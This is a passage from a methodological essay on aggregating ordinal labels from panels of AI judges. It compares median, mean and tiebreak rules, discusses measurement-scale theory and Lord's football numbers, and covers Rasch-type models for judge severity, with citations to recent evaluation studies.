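| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

If the first two judges give 2 and 4, a deciding judge that must choose between those labels can't return a 3, even if 3 is right. A deciding judge that can give any label can return a 3, but it can also overrule both of the others with a 1 or a 5. Taking the median of the three labels allows a 3 and keeps the verdict within the range of the first two.

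A median panel can also skip the third judge when the first two agree, because their shared label is the median whatever the third would have given. This still takes 2 + P calls on average, where P is the probability that the first two disagree, and P tends to be larger on longer scales because exact agreement is rarer. The mean always needs the third call, because it depends on the third label even when the first two match.

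*Peerify* (2026) measures how much accuracy can be lost when a deciding judge must pick one of two conflicting labels. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 labeled 800 claims from peer reviews as supported, partially supported, not supported or not determined. They first used the authors' replies to the reviewers, then the papers, and disagreed on 320 and 341 claims respectively. A human arbitrator then saw both labels, in random order and without the models' names, and could pick one or assign another. The arbitrator rejected both labels in 8.1% of the disagreements in the first round and 10.3% in the second. By the arbitrator's standard, a judge forced to choose between the two labels would have got all of these wrong, however well it chose, a modest loss of 3% to 4% of all 800 claims.

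### How much the deciding judge controls

A mean of three labels divides each judge's bias by three, but when one judge settles a contested item alone, the verdict carries that judge's full bias. The effect on a candidate's score then depends on how many items are contested. Suppose a judge's labels are half a level too high. That judge raises the score by 0.17 as one of three in a mean, by 0.10 as the adjudicator of 20% of the items, and by 0.30 as the adjudicator of 60%. These figures assume the same bias on every item, but contested items are often the hard ones, and a judge may be more biased on those. The risk of bias is greater if the deciding judge is related to a candidate (see "When a judge has a stake in the result" below).

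In their study of chatbots, Kwok and colleagues gave the deciding vote to one of the three judges, Qwen3-32B. Its label became the verdict in the 1.57% of judgments where all three differed, so the choice of tiebreak had little influence. Kwok and colleagues later coded low, medium and high as 0, 1 and 2. The median of a three-way split is always medium, and Qwen3-32B's label is at most one level away, so using the median instead would have changed the average score by less than 0.016. Three-way splits can be more common, even among people. In *SafeTutors* (2026), a test of AI tutors, three human annotators all disagreed on 152 of 3,600 items (4.2%), and a senior researcher chose the final label.

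An adjudicator decides many more cases if the panel must be unanimous. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) had three judges classify why AI agents had submitted faulty engineering code. Each judge could assign several of six categories, such as inadequate test coverage. Unless all three chose exactly the same set, GPT-6 Astra made the final decision based on the case and the judges' verdicts and reasons. It decided 145 of 249 cases, or 58%. Voting on each category separately would have settled every case without a fourth judge, because three judges always have a majority on a yes-or-no question. The extra call is worthwhile only if GPT-6 Astra is more accurate than that vote on the contested cases, which would take human labels to test.

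Showing the adjudicator the earlier verdicts gives it more information, but may also bias its decision towards them. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites experiments by Kapetanovic and colleagues in which judges' scores drifted towards scores they had already seen. A warning did not reduce the total effect, though it improved accuracy in one experiment. An adjudicator that grades without seeing the other labels, as in *DAFE*, avoids this problem.

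Expertise doesn't guarantee a stable decision either. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) studied how errors are labeled in chatbots' medical answers, where one adjudicator normally makes the final decision. Some passages went to two adjudicators, who agreed so little that the paper recommends treating adjudicators' decisions as another perspective on the data rather than as the truth.

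## When averaging ordered categories is meaningful

The median needs only the order of the labels, but the mean adds their numeric values, so a 1 and a 5 count the same as two 3s. Whether that makes sense depends on what the numbers stand for, and psychologists and statisticians have disagreed about this since the 1940s.

### Scale types

In the 1930s, a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science spent seven years debating whether anyone can measure human sensation. Its 19 members never agreed, mainly because they meant different things by "measurement". The psychologist Stevens responded in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) by distinguishing four types of scale, which differ in how much you can change the numbers without losing information.

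| Scale | What the numbers convey | Permitted renumbering | Statistic that becomes available | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Same or different | Any one-to-one replacement | Mode | Numbers on football shirts |
| Ordinal | Order | Any that keeps the order | Median | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Size of differences | Multiply by a positive constant, add a constant | Mean | Degrees Celsius |
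| Ratio | Ratios | Multiply by a positive constant | Coefficient of variation | Length |

A 1–5 quality scale is ordinal if we know only that a higher level is better. The numbers 1, 2, 4, 4.5 and 5 would then work equally well, because they put the levels in the same order.

In measurement theory, a statement is meaningful if no permitted renumbering can change whether it is true. "This week was warmer on average than last week" is meaningful because it holds in Fahrenheit whenever it holds in Celsius. "Today is twice as warm as yesterday" is not meaningful, because it seems true of 20 °C and 10 °C but fails when the same temperatures are given as 68 °F and 50 °F. Zand Scholten and Borsboom (2009), in *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers*, explain that a conclusion that changes with the numbering depends on an arbitrary choice by the researcher, who usually doesn't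 mention having made it.

### A reversal under renumbering

Suppose three judges give summary X the labels (2,2,5) and summary Y the labels (2,3,3). An evaluator then renumbers the five levels as 1, 2, 4, 4.5 and 5.

| Summary | Original labels | Mean | Median | New labels | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | (2,2,5) | 3 | 2 | (2,2,5) | 3 | 2 |
| Y | (2,3,3) | 2.67 | 3 | (2,4,4) | 3.33 | 4 |

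X has the higher mean with the original numbers, but Y does with the new ones. So if the scale is ordinal, saying that X has the higher mean is not meaningful. Y has the higher median with both sets of numbers.

The yes-or-no questions introduced earlier show where the reversal comes from. Write d_k for the size of the step from level k − 1 to level k, and x_k and y_k for the shares of judges who gave X and Y at least a k. Then

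mean of X − mean of Y = Σ d_k (x_k − y_k).

One judge gave X a 5 and the other two gave it a 2. Two judges gave Y a 3 and the third gave it a 2. X's mean minus Y's is therefore (d₄ + d₅ − d₃)/3, so X is ahead only if going from 3 to 5 is worth more than going from 2 to 3. It is worth twice as much with the original numbers and half as much with the new ones.

The formula also shows when the order of two means doesn't depend on how the categories are numbered. If X has at least as many yes votes as Y at every level, and more at one, X has the higher mean under every renumbering. If each is ahead at some level, an evaluator can always reverse the order by making the right step large enough. Binary labels have only one step, so no renumbering can reverse the order of two means.

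Taking the median of the judges' labels keeps single verdicts from depending on the spacing of the levels, but the leaderboard can still depend on it. Suppose the panel's median verdicts on three items are (2,2,5) for one candidate and (2,3,3) for another. If the benchmark averages the verdicts over items, the spacing still determines which candidate ranks higher. The share of items with a verdict of at least 4, for example, is a score that uses only the order of the levels.

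### The rules that survive every renumbering

*Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale* (Marichal and Mesiar, 2009) surveys theorems about combining ordinal values. One theorem covers judges who share an ordinal scale and assumes that the aggregation rule meets four conditions.

| Condition | What it requires | A rule that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | It doesn't matter which judge gave which label | Always return judge A's label |
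| Idempotent | If all judges give the same label, that label is the verdict | Return twice the median |
| Continuous | A tiny change in the labels changes the verdict only a little | Plurality |
| Preserves comparisons | Renumbering never changes which output has the higher verdict, or whether two outputs tie | Mean |

The only rules that satisfy all four are the order statistics: the lowest label, the second lowest, and so on up to the highest. With three judges these are the minimum, the median and the maximum.

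To sketch the proof, suppose a rule gives (2,3,5) the verdict 4, a label that no judge gave. Because the rule is idempotent, (4,4,4) also has the verdict 4, so the two outputs tie. Now stretch the scale so that 4 becomes 4.5 while 2, 3 and 5 stay where they are. The labels (2,3,5) haven't changed, so their verdict is still 4, but (4,4,4) has become (4.5,4.5,4.5), whose verdict is 4.5. Renumbering has broken the tie, which the fourth condition forbids. The verdict must therefore be one of the judges' own labels.

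If the verdict for (2,3,5) is the middle label, it must be the middle label for any three different labels, because some renumbering turns 2, 3 and 5 into those three. By symmetry, the same holds for every order of the judges. By continuity, it also holds when two judges agree, since (2,2,5) is the limit of triples such as (2,2.01,5).

Plurality violates the continuity condition. If ties go to the lowest label, changing the labels from (2, 4.99, 5) to (2, 5, 5) moves the plurality from 2 to 5. The objections to plurality are this kind of jump and the failure of monotonicity described earlier. The type of scale is not an objection, because plurality preserves comparisons under renumbering.

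Marichal and Mesiar single out the median for odd panels by adding the condition that reversing the scale, so that 5 is the worst level, must only reverse the verdict. The minimum fails because it becomes the maximum, and only the middle label keeps its place. An evaluator can reasonably reject this condition. If rating an output too high does more harm than rating it too low, the second-lowest label of five may be a better verdict than the median, and, like the median, it stays the same level when the levels are renumbered in the same order.

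With an even number of judges, the lower and upper medians are both order statistics, but the midpoint between them is not. Reporting the midpoint of 2 and 4 means averaging two labels, which has the same problem as the mean. Stevens made a similar point about percentiles, writing that interpolation within a class interval is "wholly out of bounds" on an ordinal scale.

### What changes with only five levels

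The theorem assumes that labels can take any value in an interval, which allowed 4 to become 4.5 above. On a scale with exactly five levels, renumbering only renames them. Three judges can give 35 combinations of labels, ignoring order, and any symmetric rule amounts to a table with a verdict for each combination. Renaming the levels leaves the table intact. This holds even for the mean rounded to the nearest level, if the evaluator records the verdicts once and never recalculates them from new numbers.

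Marichal and Mesiar show that two judges on a scale of k levels allow k^(k²) rules, or about 3 × 10¹⁷ for five levels. Only four rules for two judges work on every ordered scale, whatever its number of levels: the first judge's label, the second judge's label, the lower label and the higher label. So the theorem applies to evaluators who want a rule that doesn't depend on the number of levels, which is sensible because that number is often arbitrary. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), which expressly treats its judges' scores as ordinal, tried scales of 2, 4, 7 and 10 points for the same task.

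An evaluator committed to one five-level scale can still use the rounded mean. But the theory of scale types gives no reason to prefer the rounded mean's table to any other, so the evaluator needs another reason, such as agreement with human labels.

Marichal and Mesiar call a rule on a finite scale smooth if changing one judge's label by one level changes the verdict by at most one level. Smoothness is the finite counterpart of continuity. The median and the rounded mean are smooth, but plurality with ties going to the lowest label is not, since changing (1,5,5) to (1,4,5) drops the verdict from 5 to 1.

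### When each judge has its own scale

All of this assumes that a 3 from one judge means the same as a 3 from another. Without that assumption, an evaluator may renumber each judge's labels separately, and far fewer rules remain meaningful. Marichal and Mesiar report that an idempotent rule that preserves comparisons under all such renumberings must always return the same judge's label, so it cannot treat the judges alike. The result resembles Arrow's theorem on voting (see "What social choice theory says about the rules" below).

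The median fails here even if the judges differ only in severity. Suppose judges A, B and C give output V the labels 1, 3 and 4, and output W the labels 2, 2 and 5. The medians are 3 and 2, so V comes first. Suppose also that judge A is two levels more severe than the others, and the evaluator corrects for this by adding 2 to all of A's labels. V's labels become 3, 3 and 4, and W's become 4, 2 and 5. The medians are now 3 and 4, so W comes first.

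The mean does better in this case because it puts W first both before the correction (3 to 2.67) and after it (3.67 to 3.33). Adding a constant to all of one judge's labels raises every output's mean by the same amount, so it can't change their order. This holds only if every judge labels both outputs. It is also only approximate near the ends of the scale, where a severe judge has no room to go lower.

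| What the judges' scales have in common | Order of two means | Order of two medians |
|---|---|---|
| One scale with equal steps | Safe | Safe |
| One scale with steps of unknown size | Can reverse | Safe |
| Equal steps, but different severity | Safe | Can reverse |
| Nothing: each judge has its own ordinal scale | Can reverse | Can reverse |

The usual argument for the median, which is based on scale types, is therefore incomplete. The median doesn't require equal steps between levels, but it still requires judges to mean the same thing by each level.

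### Does a common prompt give a common scale?

Evaluators normally give every judge on a panel the same rubric, but the judges may still use different scales. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) models a judge as forming an impression of quality that can take any value, then reporting the number of the band the impression falls in. The boundaries between bands may differ from one wording of the prompt to another, so even one judge can have several scales. Two judges given the same wording can also have different boundaries.

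Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, found that nine language models differed in severity when given the same ten survey questions, word for word, about the hatefulness of up to 5,990 social media comments. In a larger group of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be more severe, giving lower ratings for hatefulness (correlation 0.52). A panel that mixes large and small models may therefore also mix scales.

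Some of the answer scales also worked badly for the models as a group. On the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the boundaries between the five answers were out of order, so some middle answers were not the most likely choice at any degree of hatefulness. The models still agreed with one another fairly well on the violence question, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758, where 1 is perfect agreement. Models can therefore agree fairly well on answers even when the levels don't work as a scale.

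The order of the comments was preserved much better. Scores based on the models' ratings ranked the comments in nearly the same order as scores based on human ratings (Spearman correlation 0.916), although the most serious questions were much further apart on the models' scale. The models were rating people's comments, but the very different pass rates of the three judges in the Office Comprehension Benchmark suggest the same is true for AI outputs.

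Judges given the same prompt thus seem to rank items similarly but not to use the same scale. Real panels probably fall between the last two rows of the table above, with judges that differ in severity and somewhat in spacing. Neither the mean nor the median is fully safe for such panels. An evaluator can try to estimate the differences and correct for them (see "Estimating the spacing of the scale and the severity of each judge" below).

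### Lord's football numbers

Defenders of averaging have three main arguments, which support different conclusions. The most radical is that scale types have no bearing on statistics. *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers* (Lord, 1953), a two-page parable, is the best-known source of this argument. In it, a retired professor sells two-digit shirt numbers to football teams from a vending machine. The freshmen complain that their 1,600 numbers are too low. The professor asks a statistician for help but protests when the statistician starts to add the numbers, because they only identify players and aren't even ordinal.

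The statistician carries on, because "the numbers don't remember where they came from". All the numbers in the machine have a mean of 54.3 and a standard deviation of 16.0, while the freshmen's have a mean of 50.3. The difference is (54.3 − 50.3)/(16.0/√1600) = 10 standard errors. By Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a hundred times. The professor then draws over a billion samples of 1,600, and only two have means as far from 54.3 as the freshmen's. The forbidden averaging has shown that someone evidently tampered with the machine.

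Zand Scholten and Borsboom reply that the statistician's conclusion is about the machine, not the players. The numbers are nominal as names for players, but their mean is on an interval scale when used as evidence of how far the machine leans towards low numbers. For instance, mixing the output of two machines in equal parts gives a mean halfway between theirs. On this reading, the parable follows Stevens's rule. Lord himself wrote a year after the parable that researchers should use methods based on order if they want their conclusion about an ordinal property not to depend on the numbering.

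This reply seems right, and it separates two uses of an average label. One is to detect changes in the judge. If a judge's average falls from 3.9 to 3.4 on the same outputs after an update, the judge has changed, whatever its numbers measure. The other is to show which candidate's outputs are better, as a leaderboard is meant to do, and the parable doesn't support using averages that way.

In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson (1993) argue more moderately that a scale's type depends on the question being asked. At one reception, guests got raffle tickets numbered in order of arrival, and number 126 won. One guest checked whether that was her ticket, using the number as a name, then remarked that there didn't seem to be 126 people in the room, using it as a count. Labels from AI judges can likewise be ordinal for one purpose and more than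 ordinal for another.

### Robustness in practice

The second argument is that unequal steps rarely do much harm. Stevens partly accepted this. He wrote that means of ordinal data often lead to "fruitful results", that banning them would probably serve no good purpose, and that they are wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal. Velleman and Wilkinson cite 1966 simulations by Baker, Hardyck and Petrinovich, in which the distinction between ordinal and interval scales made little difference for typical data. They also cite the statistician John Tukey, who objected that treating a slightly miscalibrated measurement as merely ordinal discards much of its information.

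Velleman and Wilkinson themselves find the argument from simulations somewhat ad hoc. It relies partly on the central limit theorem, under which the mean of many labels is roughly normally distributed. This helps justify the usual significance tests, but it doesn't make the steps between categories equal. Tukey's point is stronger, though it depends on how large the errors are.

How unequal the steps must be to reverse a ranking is easy to work out. Suppose two candidates have received many labels, with these shares at or above each level:

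| Candidate | At least 2 | At least 3 | At least 4 | A 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 95% | 80% | 55% | 30% | 3.60 |
| Q | 98% | 88% | 50% | 20% | 3.56 |

P is ahead by 5 and 10 percentage points at the top two levels, 15 in total, and behind by 3 and 8 at the other two, 11 in total. P's lead in the mean is therefore at least 0.15 d_min − 0.11 d_max, where d_min and d_max are the smallest and largest steps. P stays ahead as long as the largest step is less than 15/11, or 1.36, times the smallest. If the two lower steps are 40% larger than the two upper ones, Q comes out ahead. In the example of X and Y, the limit on this ratio is 2. A candidate that leads at every level has the higher mean whatever the step sizes.

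So averaging is robust when one candidate is clearly better, but fragile when two candidates are close and one has more outputs rated excellent and more rated poor. Steps that differ in size by 40% are plausible for AI judges. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that judges' scores bunch near the top of the scale. On a 1–10 scale, the better of two responses often received more than 8, and the worse one only slightly less. The difference between an 8 and a 9 may then cover a large part of the range of quality among the responses judges score, and the difference between a 2 and a 3 hardly any of it.

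Velleman and Wilkinson point out that trimmed means range from the mean to the median, depending on how many labels they drop, and that Stevens's scale types cannot classify the rules in between. With five judges, dropping the highest and lowest labels still leaves three to average, so the result depends on the size of the steps between categories.

### Levels with stated values

The third argument is that averaging is correct if the evaluator knows what each level is worth. Velleman and Wilkinson quote the psychologist Louis Guttman, who thought that asking which statistics are permitted was the wrong question. "What is required is a loss function to be minimized", he wrote, meaning a measure of how bad each error is.

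Suppose the levels stand for the time an editor needs to make a summary usable: nothing for a 5, 5 minutes for a 4, 20 minutes for a 3, an hour for a 2 and three hours for a 1. Summary X, labeled (2,2,5), then averages 40 minutes, and summary Y, labeled (2,3,3), averages about 33. Minutes are on a ratio scale, so this comparison is meaningful, and Y is better even though X has the higher mean label. When each level has a stated value, averaging those values is justified, but averaging the numbers 1 to 5 is justified only if the values are evenly spaced.

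The argument also requires judges to use the levels as described. A rubric can define a 3 as 20 minutes, but a judge may give a 3 to anything that looks mediocre. The stated values must also be consistent. Those of one Thai bar examination scale are not, because its score ranges overlap and invert (see "When judges make the same mistakes" below).

Counting yes-or-no criteria is a common way to get values without estimating them. In *DLawBench*, for example, a difference of 0.1 between two of a judge's scores always represents the same share of the criteria, so averaging the scores is meaningful as a count. Whether the average measures legal quality depends on whether the criteria matter equally.

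### Errors from treating ordinal data as metric

Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, make the main modern case against averaging. They examined articles in three psychology journals that mentioned Likert scales, which are ratings from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Every article that analysed ordinal data treated the ratings as metric, meaning as numbers with equal steps. Liddell and Kruschke showed that this can produce false alarms (finding a difference that doesn't exist), misses (failing to find a real one), and even inversions, where the group with the lower true mean gets the higher average rating.

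When a scale has a top category, mean labels can rank candidates in the opposite order from their average quality. Suppose quality has a natural unit, labels 1 to 4 correspond to 1 to 4 units, and label 5 covers everything from 5 units up. If half of one candidate's outputs have 9 units of quality and half have 2, its average quality is 5.5 units, but its mean label is 3.5 because the 9-unit outputs are labeled 5. If all of another candidate's outputs have 4 units, its mean label is 4, which is higher than the first candidate's even though its average quality is lower.

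Adding more items with the same mix would not change this. Neither would adding more judges with the same boundaries, since they would all give the same labels. This fits Liddell and Kruschke's finding that averaging several ordinal measurements doesn't reduce the errors. Using the panel's median instead of its mean wouldn't help either, because the judges agree on every item.

Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, apply the argument to AI leaderboards. They write that leaderboards routinely treat ordinal scores as interval data and that this produces systematic inversions. They cite Liddell and Kruschke, who showed that inversions can happen, but not how often they happen on leaderboards. Katoch and colleagues' own test on the benchmark MT-Bench doesn't show this either, because it corrects for other problems, namely response position,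 response length and favouritism towards a judge's own model family.

Liddell and Kruschke also need a scale with meaningful distances. To identify an inversion, they compare average labels with the "true" means of a hidden quantity, and a purely ordinal scale has no true means. Their remedy, the ordered-probit model, gets distances by assuming that the hidden quantity is normally distributed. They mainly argue that the numbers 1 to 5 are a poor substitute for the quantity whose mean people want, rather than defending Stevens's ban on means.

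Whether the inversion above is a mistake also depends on the user. A user who can keep the best outputs and discard the rest should prefer the first candidate, but one who must use every output, and for whom a 2 is a disaster, may well prefer the second.

### Conditions under which each side is right

Averaging is justified if the labels are binary, if the levels have stated values that judges follow, or if one candidate leads at every level of a scale that the judges share. It is also justified when one of these conditions nearly holds, provided that the lead is too large for any plausible difference in step size to reverse. It is not justified if two candidates lead at different levels by similar amounts, if many outputs are at the top or bottom of the scale, or if the conclusion is about how much better one candidate is. Even when nobody disputes the order of the levels, an increase from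 2 to 3 is twice as large as one from 4 to 4.5 only if the steps are equal.

Evaluators can often tell which case applies from labels they already have. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) proposes a reporting standard for AI judges' scores that includes the full distribution of scores and the share that passes each of a series of thresholds. From those shares, evaluators can see whether two candidates lead at different thresholds and calculate how unequal the steps between categories would have to be to reverse the candidates' order.

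## Estimating the spacing of the scale and the severity of each judge

An evaluator can also estimate how far apart the labels are, instead of averaging them or using only their order. A threshold model treats quality as a continuous quantity that can't be observed directly, and each label covers a range of it. The model estimates where each range ends and how severe each judge is. Researchers in educational testing developed such models because human examiners also give the same essay different grades.

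### The many-facet Rasch model

Linacre, Wright and Lunz (1990), in *A Facets Model for Judgmental Scoring*, extended Georg Rasch's model of test answers to cover judges. Their formula gives the log odds that judge j gives candidate n the label k rather than k − 1 on item i:

log(P_k / P_{k−1}) = B_n − D_i − C_j − F_k.

B_n is the candidate's ability, D_i the item's difficulty, C_j the judge's severity and F_k the threshold for label k. All four are measured in logits on the same scale, and the thresholds need not be evenly spaced. Raising ability by one logit multiplies the odds of the higher of two neighbouring labels by e, about 2.7, and raising severity by one logit divides them by e.

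Suppose the thresholds for the labels 2 to 5 are −3, −1, 1 and 3, the candidate's ability is 1 and the item's difficulty is 0. One judge has a severity of 1 and the other −1. The log odds of a 3 over a 2 are then 1 − 0 − 1 + 1 = 1 for the severe judge and 1 − 0 + 1 + 1 = 3 for the lenient one. Doing this for every pair of neighbouring labels gives these probabilities:

| Judge | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average label |
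|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 1% | 21% | 56% | 21% | 1% | 3.00 |
| Lenient | 0% | 1% | 21% | 57% | 21% | 3.98 |

The same output most likely gets a 3 from one judge and a 4 from the other, and the model attributes the gap to the judges. Adding one level to the severe judge's labels would correct for this gap almost as well here, but not near the top of the scale. For an output with an ability of 5, the average labels would be 4.71 and 4.95 because neither judge can go above a 5, even though their severities still differ by two logits.

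### What the model needs

The first requirement is that the judges grade overlapping sets of candidates. If one judge grades only candidates P and Q and another grades only R and S, high scores for R and S may reflect the candidates' ability or the second judge's leniency. Winsteps' *Subset reconnection*, a manual page for the Facets software, gives a similar example and concludes that the data can't show which explanation is right. Winsteps' *Subset connectedness* adds that the missing links don't affect standard errors, so an evaluator can't detect the problem from them.

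Judges' work can overlap enough even if each judge grades only part of it. Linacre and colleagues analysed a certification exam in which 15 judges graded 287 candidates. Three judges divided each candidate's 15 answers among them, with one judge per answer. The trios varied, so shared candidates linked all the judges. After the correction for severity, a candidate with 25 of 45 points had nearly the same score as one with 33 (0.43 and 0.41 logits). *Rating, Judges and Fairness* suggests two other designs, in which all judges grade a few common pieces of work or the evaluator assigns candidates to judges at random.

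A judge's scores also need to be linked across model updates. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models grade 977 Brazilian student essays on a scale from 0 to 1000. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave scores 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5, so a leaderboard that mixed their grades would penalise whichever candidates the newer version graded. Grading the same 20 essays with both versions gave at least an 86% chance of detecting the change in four of the five updates studied.

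The model also needs enough labels in every category. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* points out that if a judge uses only 3, 4 and 5, the labels determine two thresholds instead of four. AI judges often leave parts of a scale nearly empty. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies in which they avoided the extremes. In other tests, their scores bunched near the top. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* found that on a 1–5 scale, Llama 70B gave the better of two responses a higher score only 50.1% of the time, and InternLM2.5 20B only 16.9%, with many ties. If each judge gives two outputs the same label, no threshold model can separate them.

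The last assumption is that a judge's severity does not depend on the candidate. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) calls this potentially unrealistic even for human raters. Sunkavalli's AI judges scored the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays 62 points above the human scores and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Part of this difference is an artefact, because essays with unusually low human scores include some that the human graders underrated. Sunkavalli therefore used English essays with two human scores each, grouping the essays by one score and comparing the AI scores with the other. The AI judges still compressed the scale on two of the four essay sets, but they did not on the third, and the pattern reversed on the fourth.

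An evaluator can add a term for each combination of judge and candidate, which may reveal that one judge is unusually generous to one candidate (see "When a judge has a stake in the result" below). But if all judges are equally generous to a candidate, the evaluator needs outside evidence, such as human labels, to distinguish that generosity from higher quality.

### When the model gives the same order as the mean

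If every judge grades every candidate on the same items, the Rasch model ranks the candidates exactly as their mean labels do. To see why, count a label of 1 as no steps and a 5 as four steps, and let T_n be the total number of steps in candidate n's labels. Multiplying the probabilities of all the labels gives an expression in which B_n appears in the numerator only as

exp(B_n T_n).

The labels therefore affect the ability estimate only through their total, which is what Linacre and colleagues mean by calling the step counts sufficient statistics. The estimated ability is the value at which the expected total equals the actual one, and the expected total rises with ability. Since all candidates have the same judges and items, a higher total means a higher estimate. This is true however unevenly the thresholds are spaced, and even if each judge has its own.

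The Rasch model ranks summary X from the previous section, with the labels (2,2,5), above summary Y, with (2,3,3), whatever the thresholds are, because X has six steps and Y has five. Estimating the spacing therefore doesn't settle the dispute about averaging as one might expect.

Another threshold model can put Y first. In the graded response model, which *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* uses, the probability of a label of at least k is

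P(label ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(q − b_k))),

where q is the quality, b_k is the boundary below label k and a measures how sharply the judge distinguishes levels of quality. With a = 2 and boundaries at −3, −1, 1 and 3 for all three judges, the most likely quality is −0.97 for X and −0.69 for Y. A single 5 beside two 2s has limited pull in this model, much as it has in the median. Choosing a threshold model thus involves some of the same judgment as choosing between the mean and the median.

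With complete data, the Rasch model can still estimate distances between candidates and flag judges whose labels fit badly. The model matters for the ranking when candidates have different judges. *CompanionBench* (2026), a test of AI companions, excludes judges from the candidate's own model family. On the English conversations, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.48 above the common level, GPT-5.1 0.01 below it and Claude Opus 4.8 0.47 below it. An Anthropic candidate is therefore judged without Claude, the most severe judge, and the other two score 0.23 too high on average. An OpenAI candidate keeps the most lenient and the most severe judge, whose errors nearly cancel.

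Claude Opus 4.8 ranked first by the plain mean, third after each judge's offset was subtracted, and second under the benchmark's full item-response model. On the Chinese conversations, the gap between the most lenient and most severe judges was 0.61 instead of 0.95, too small to change the top of the table.

In a simulation with 30 candidates, Katoch and colleagues likewise found that a corrected model outperformed simple averaging by the most when the schedule of comparisons was unbalanced. Severity may also matter little for choosing a judge. When Sunkavalli ranked judges by agreement with human scores, correcting for severity produced no rank reversal larger than chance could explain, though the test could have detected only large reversals.

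### A scale built from AI labels alone

Evaluators often have no human labels and must estimate the scale from the AI judges' labels alone. To test this approach, Sachdeva and Boudol fitted the Rasch model to nine AI models' answers about hateful comments and compared the result with a scale based on 11,143 human annotators. The two sets of comment scores had a rank correlation of 0.916, so the AI labels recovered most of the human scale's ordering.

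Sachdeva and Boudol first merged answer categories in the same way as the researchers who built the human scale. Those researchers had reduced several five-answer questions to two answers because people didn't use the middle ones consistently either. With all five answers kept, the models' thresholds were in order for four questions, including those on sentiment and respect, and two more questions had only one pair out of order.

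Thresholds can be out of order, as they were on the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide mentioned earlier. If the threshold for a 3 is at 1 logit and the threshold for a 4 is at −1, a 3 is more likely than a 2 only above 1, and more likely than a 4 only below −1. No level of quality satisfies both conditions, so a 3 is never the most likely label. The usual remedy is to merge it with a neighbouring label.

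The two scales also differed in what counts as severe. Around 88% of both people and models said that one comment about disabled people called for violence, but 75% of people and only 11% of models said it called for genocide. The models' severity also changed with the group a comment targeted, with a statistically significant shift in 82 of 126 combinations of model and group. This violates the assumption that severity is constant, although the overall order stayed the same.

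Summaries of news articles gave a much weaker result. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* fitted separate Rasch models to 17 AI judges and eight human raters, and the two sets of quality estimates correlated at only 0.37. Comparing the seven largest judges with the three human experts raised the correlation to 0.69. All the judges were small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and summaries probably differ less in quality than comments differ in hatefulness.

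The AI scale was nevertheless more precise. Its reliability, the share of variation in the estimates that isn't measurement error, was 0.95, compared with 0.86 for the human scale. Judges that agree with one another can produce a scale that precisely measures something other than what people mean by quality (see "When judges make the same mistakes" below).

### Right order, wrong level

A judge can rank outputs correctly and still place all of them too low. In an example from *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, a worker rates five summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and a judge rates them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If a rating of 7 or higher means "usable without edits", the worker accepts three summaries and the judge accepts none.

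The study compared 33 configurations of AI judges with workers who had rated AI answers to tasks from their own occupations. The workers accepted 61.1% of the answers, while the judges' acceptance rates ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%. Claude Opus 4.7 and a fine-tuned judge ordered pairs of answers about equally well (59.5% and 59.6% correct), but their average scores were 4.4 points apart on the nine-point scale.

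Even the ordering was only modestly accurate. The best configuration ordered 65.8% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing and 64.3% for a simple regression on the words in each answer. Only one worker rated each answer, so some of the errors may be the workers'. But random errors by workers wouldn't explain why 29 of the 33 configurations gave lower ratings on average than the workers did.

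Sunkavalli's judges also ordered the work about equally well but differed in severity. Their correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, but the most lenient judge's average score was 219 points higher than the most severe judge's. On the English essays, the average scores of two trained people differed by at most 1% of the scale, while those of the AI judges differed by 15% to 33%.

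Correcting a judge's average score may not correct its acceptance rate. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, GPT-OSS-120B scored only 0.12 points above the workers on average but accepted 78.4% of the answers, because its scores bunched near the threshold. After a calibration that removed nearly all bias in the means, the typical judge's acceptance rate was still off by 10.7 percentage points. Calibrating the probability of acceptance directly reduced the error to 0.1 percentage points or less. But a constant estimated from the workers' labels did about as well without using the judge, so a correct overall rate is little evidence that the judge accepts the right answers.

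A judge that scores at the wrong level can also distort the size of the differences between candidates, even when all judges rank them alike. *CoMPASS* (2026) measures how far chatbots encourage one-sided emotional attachment. Its two judges ranked the candidates almost identically (0.98), but the highest score was 7.1 times the lowest with one judge and 2.4 times with the other, which rarely gave a 0. *CoMPASS* therefore presents the ranking as its main finding and treats the sizes of the differences as specific to its primary judge.

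### The numbers in the prompt

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked 12 graduate students and six language models to grade 150 items on three different scales. They measured agreement between the average person and the average model with the intraclass correlation. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it falls when one side scores consistently higher.

| Scale | Intraclass correlation | Average error, as a share of the scale |
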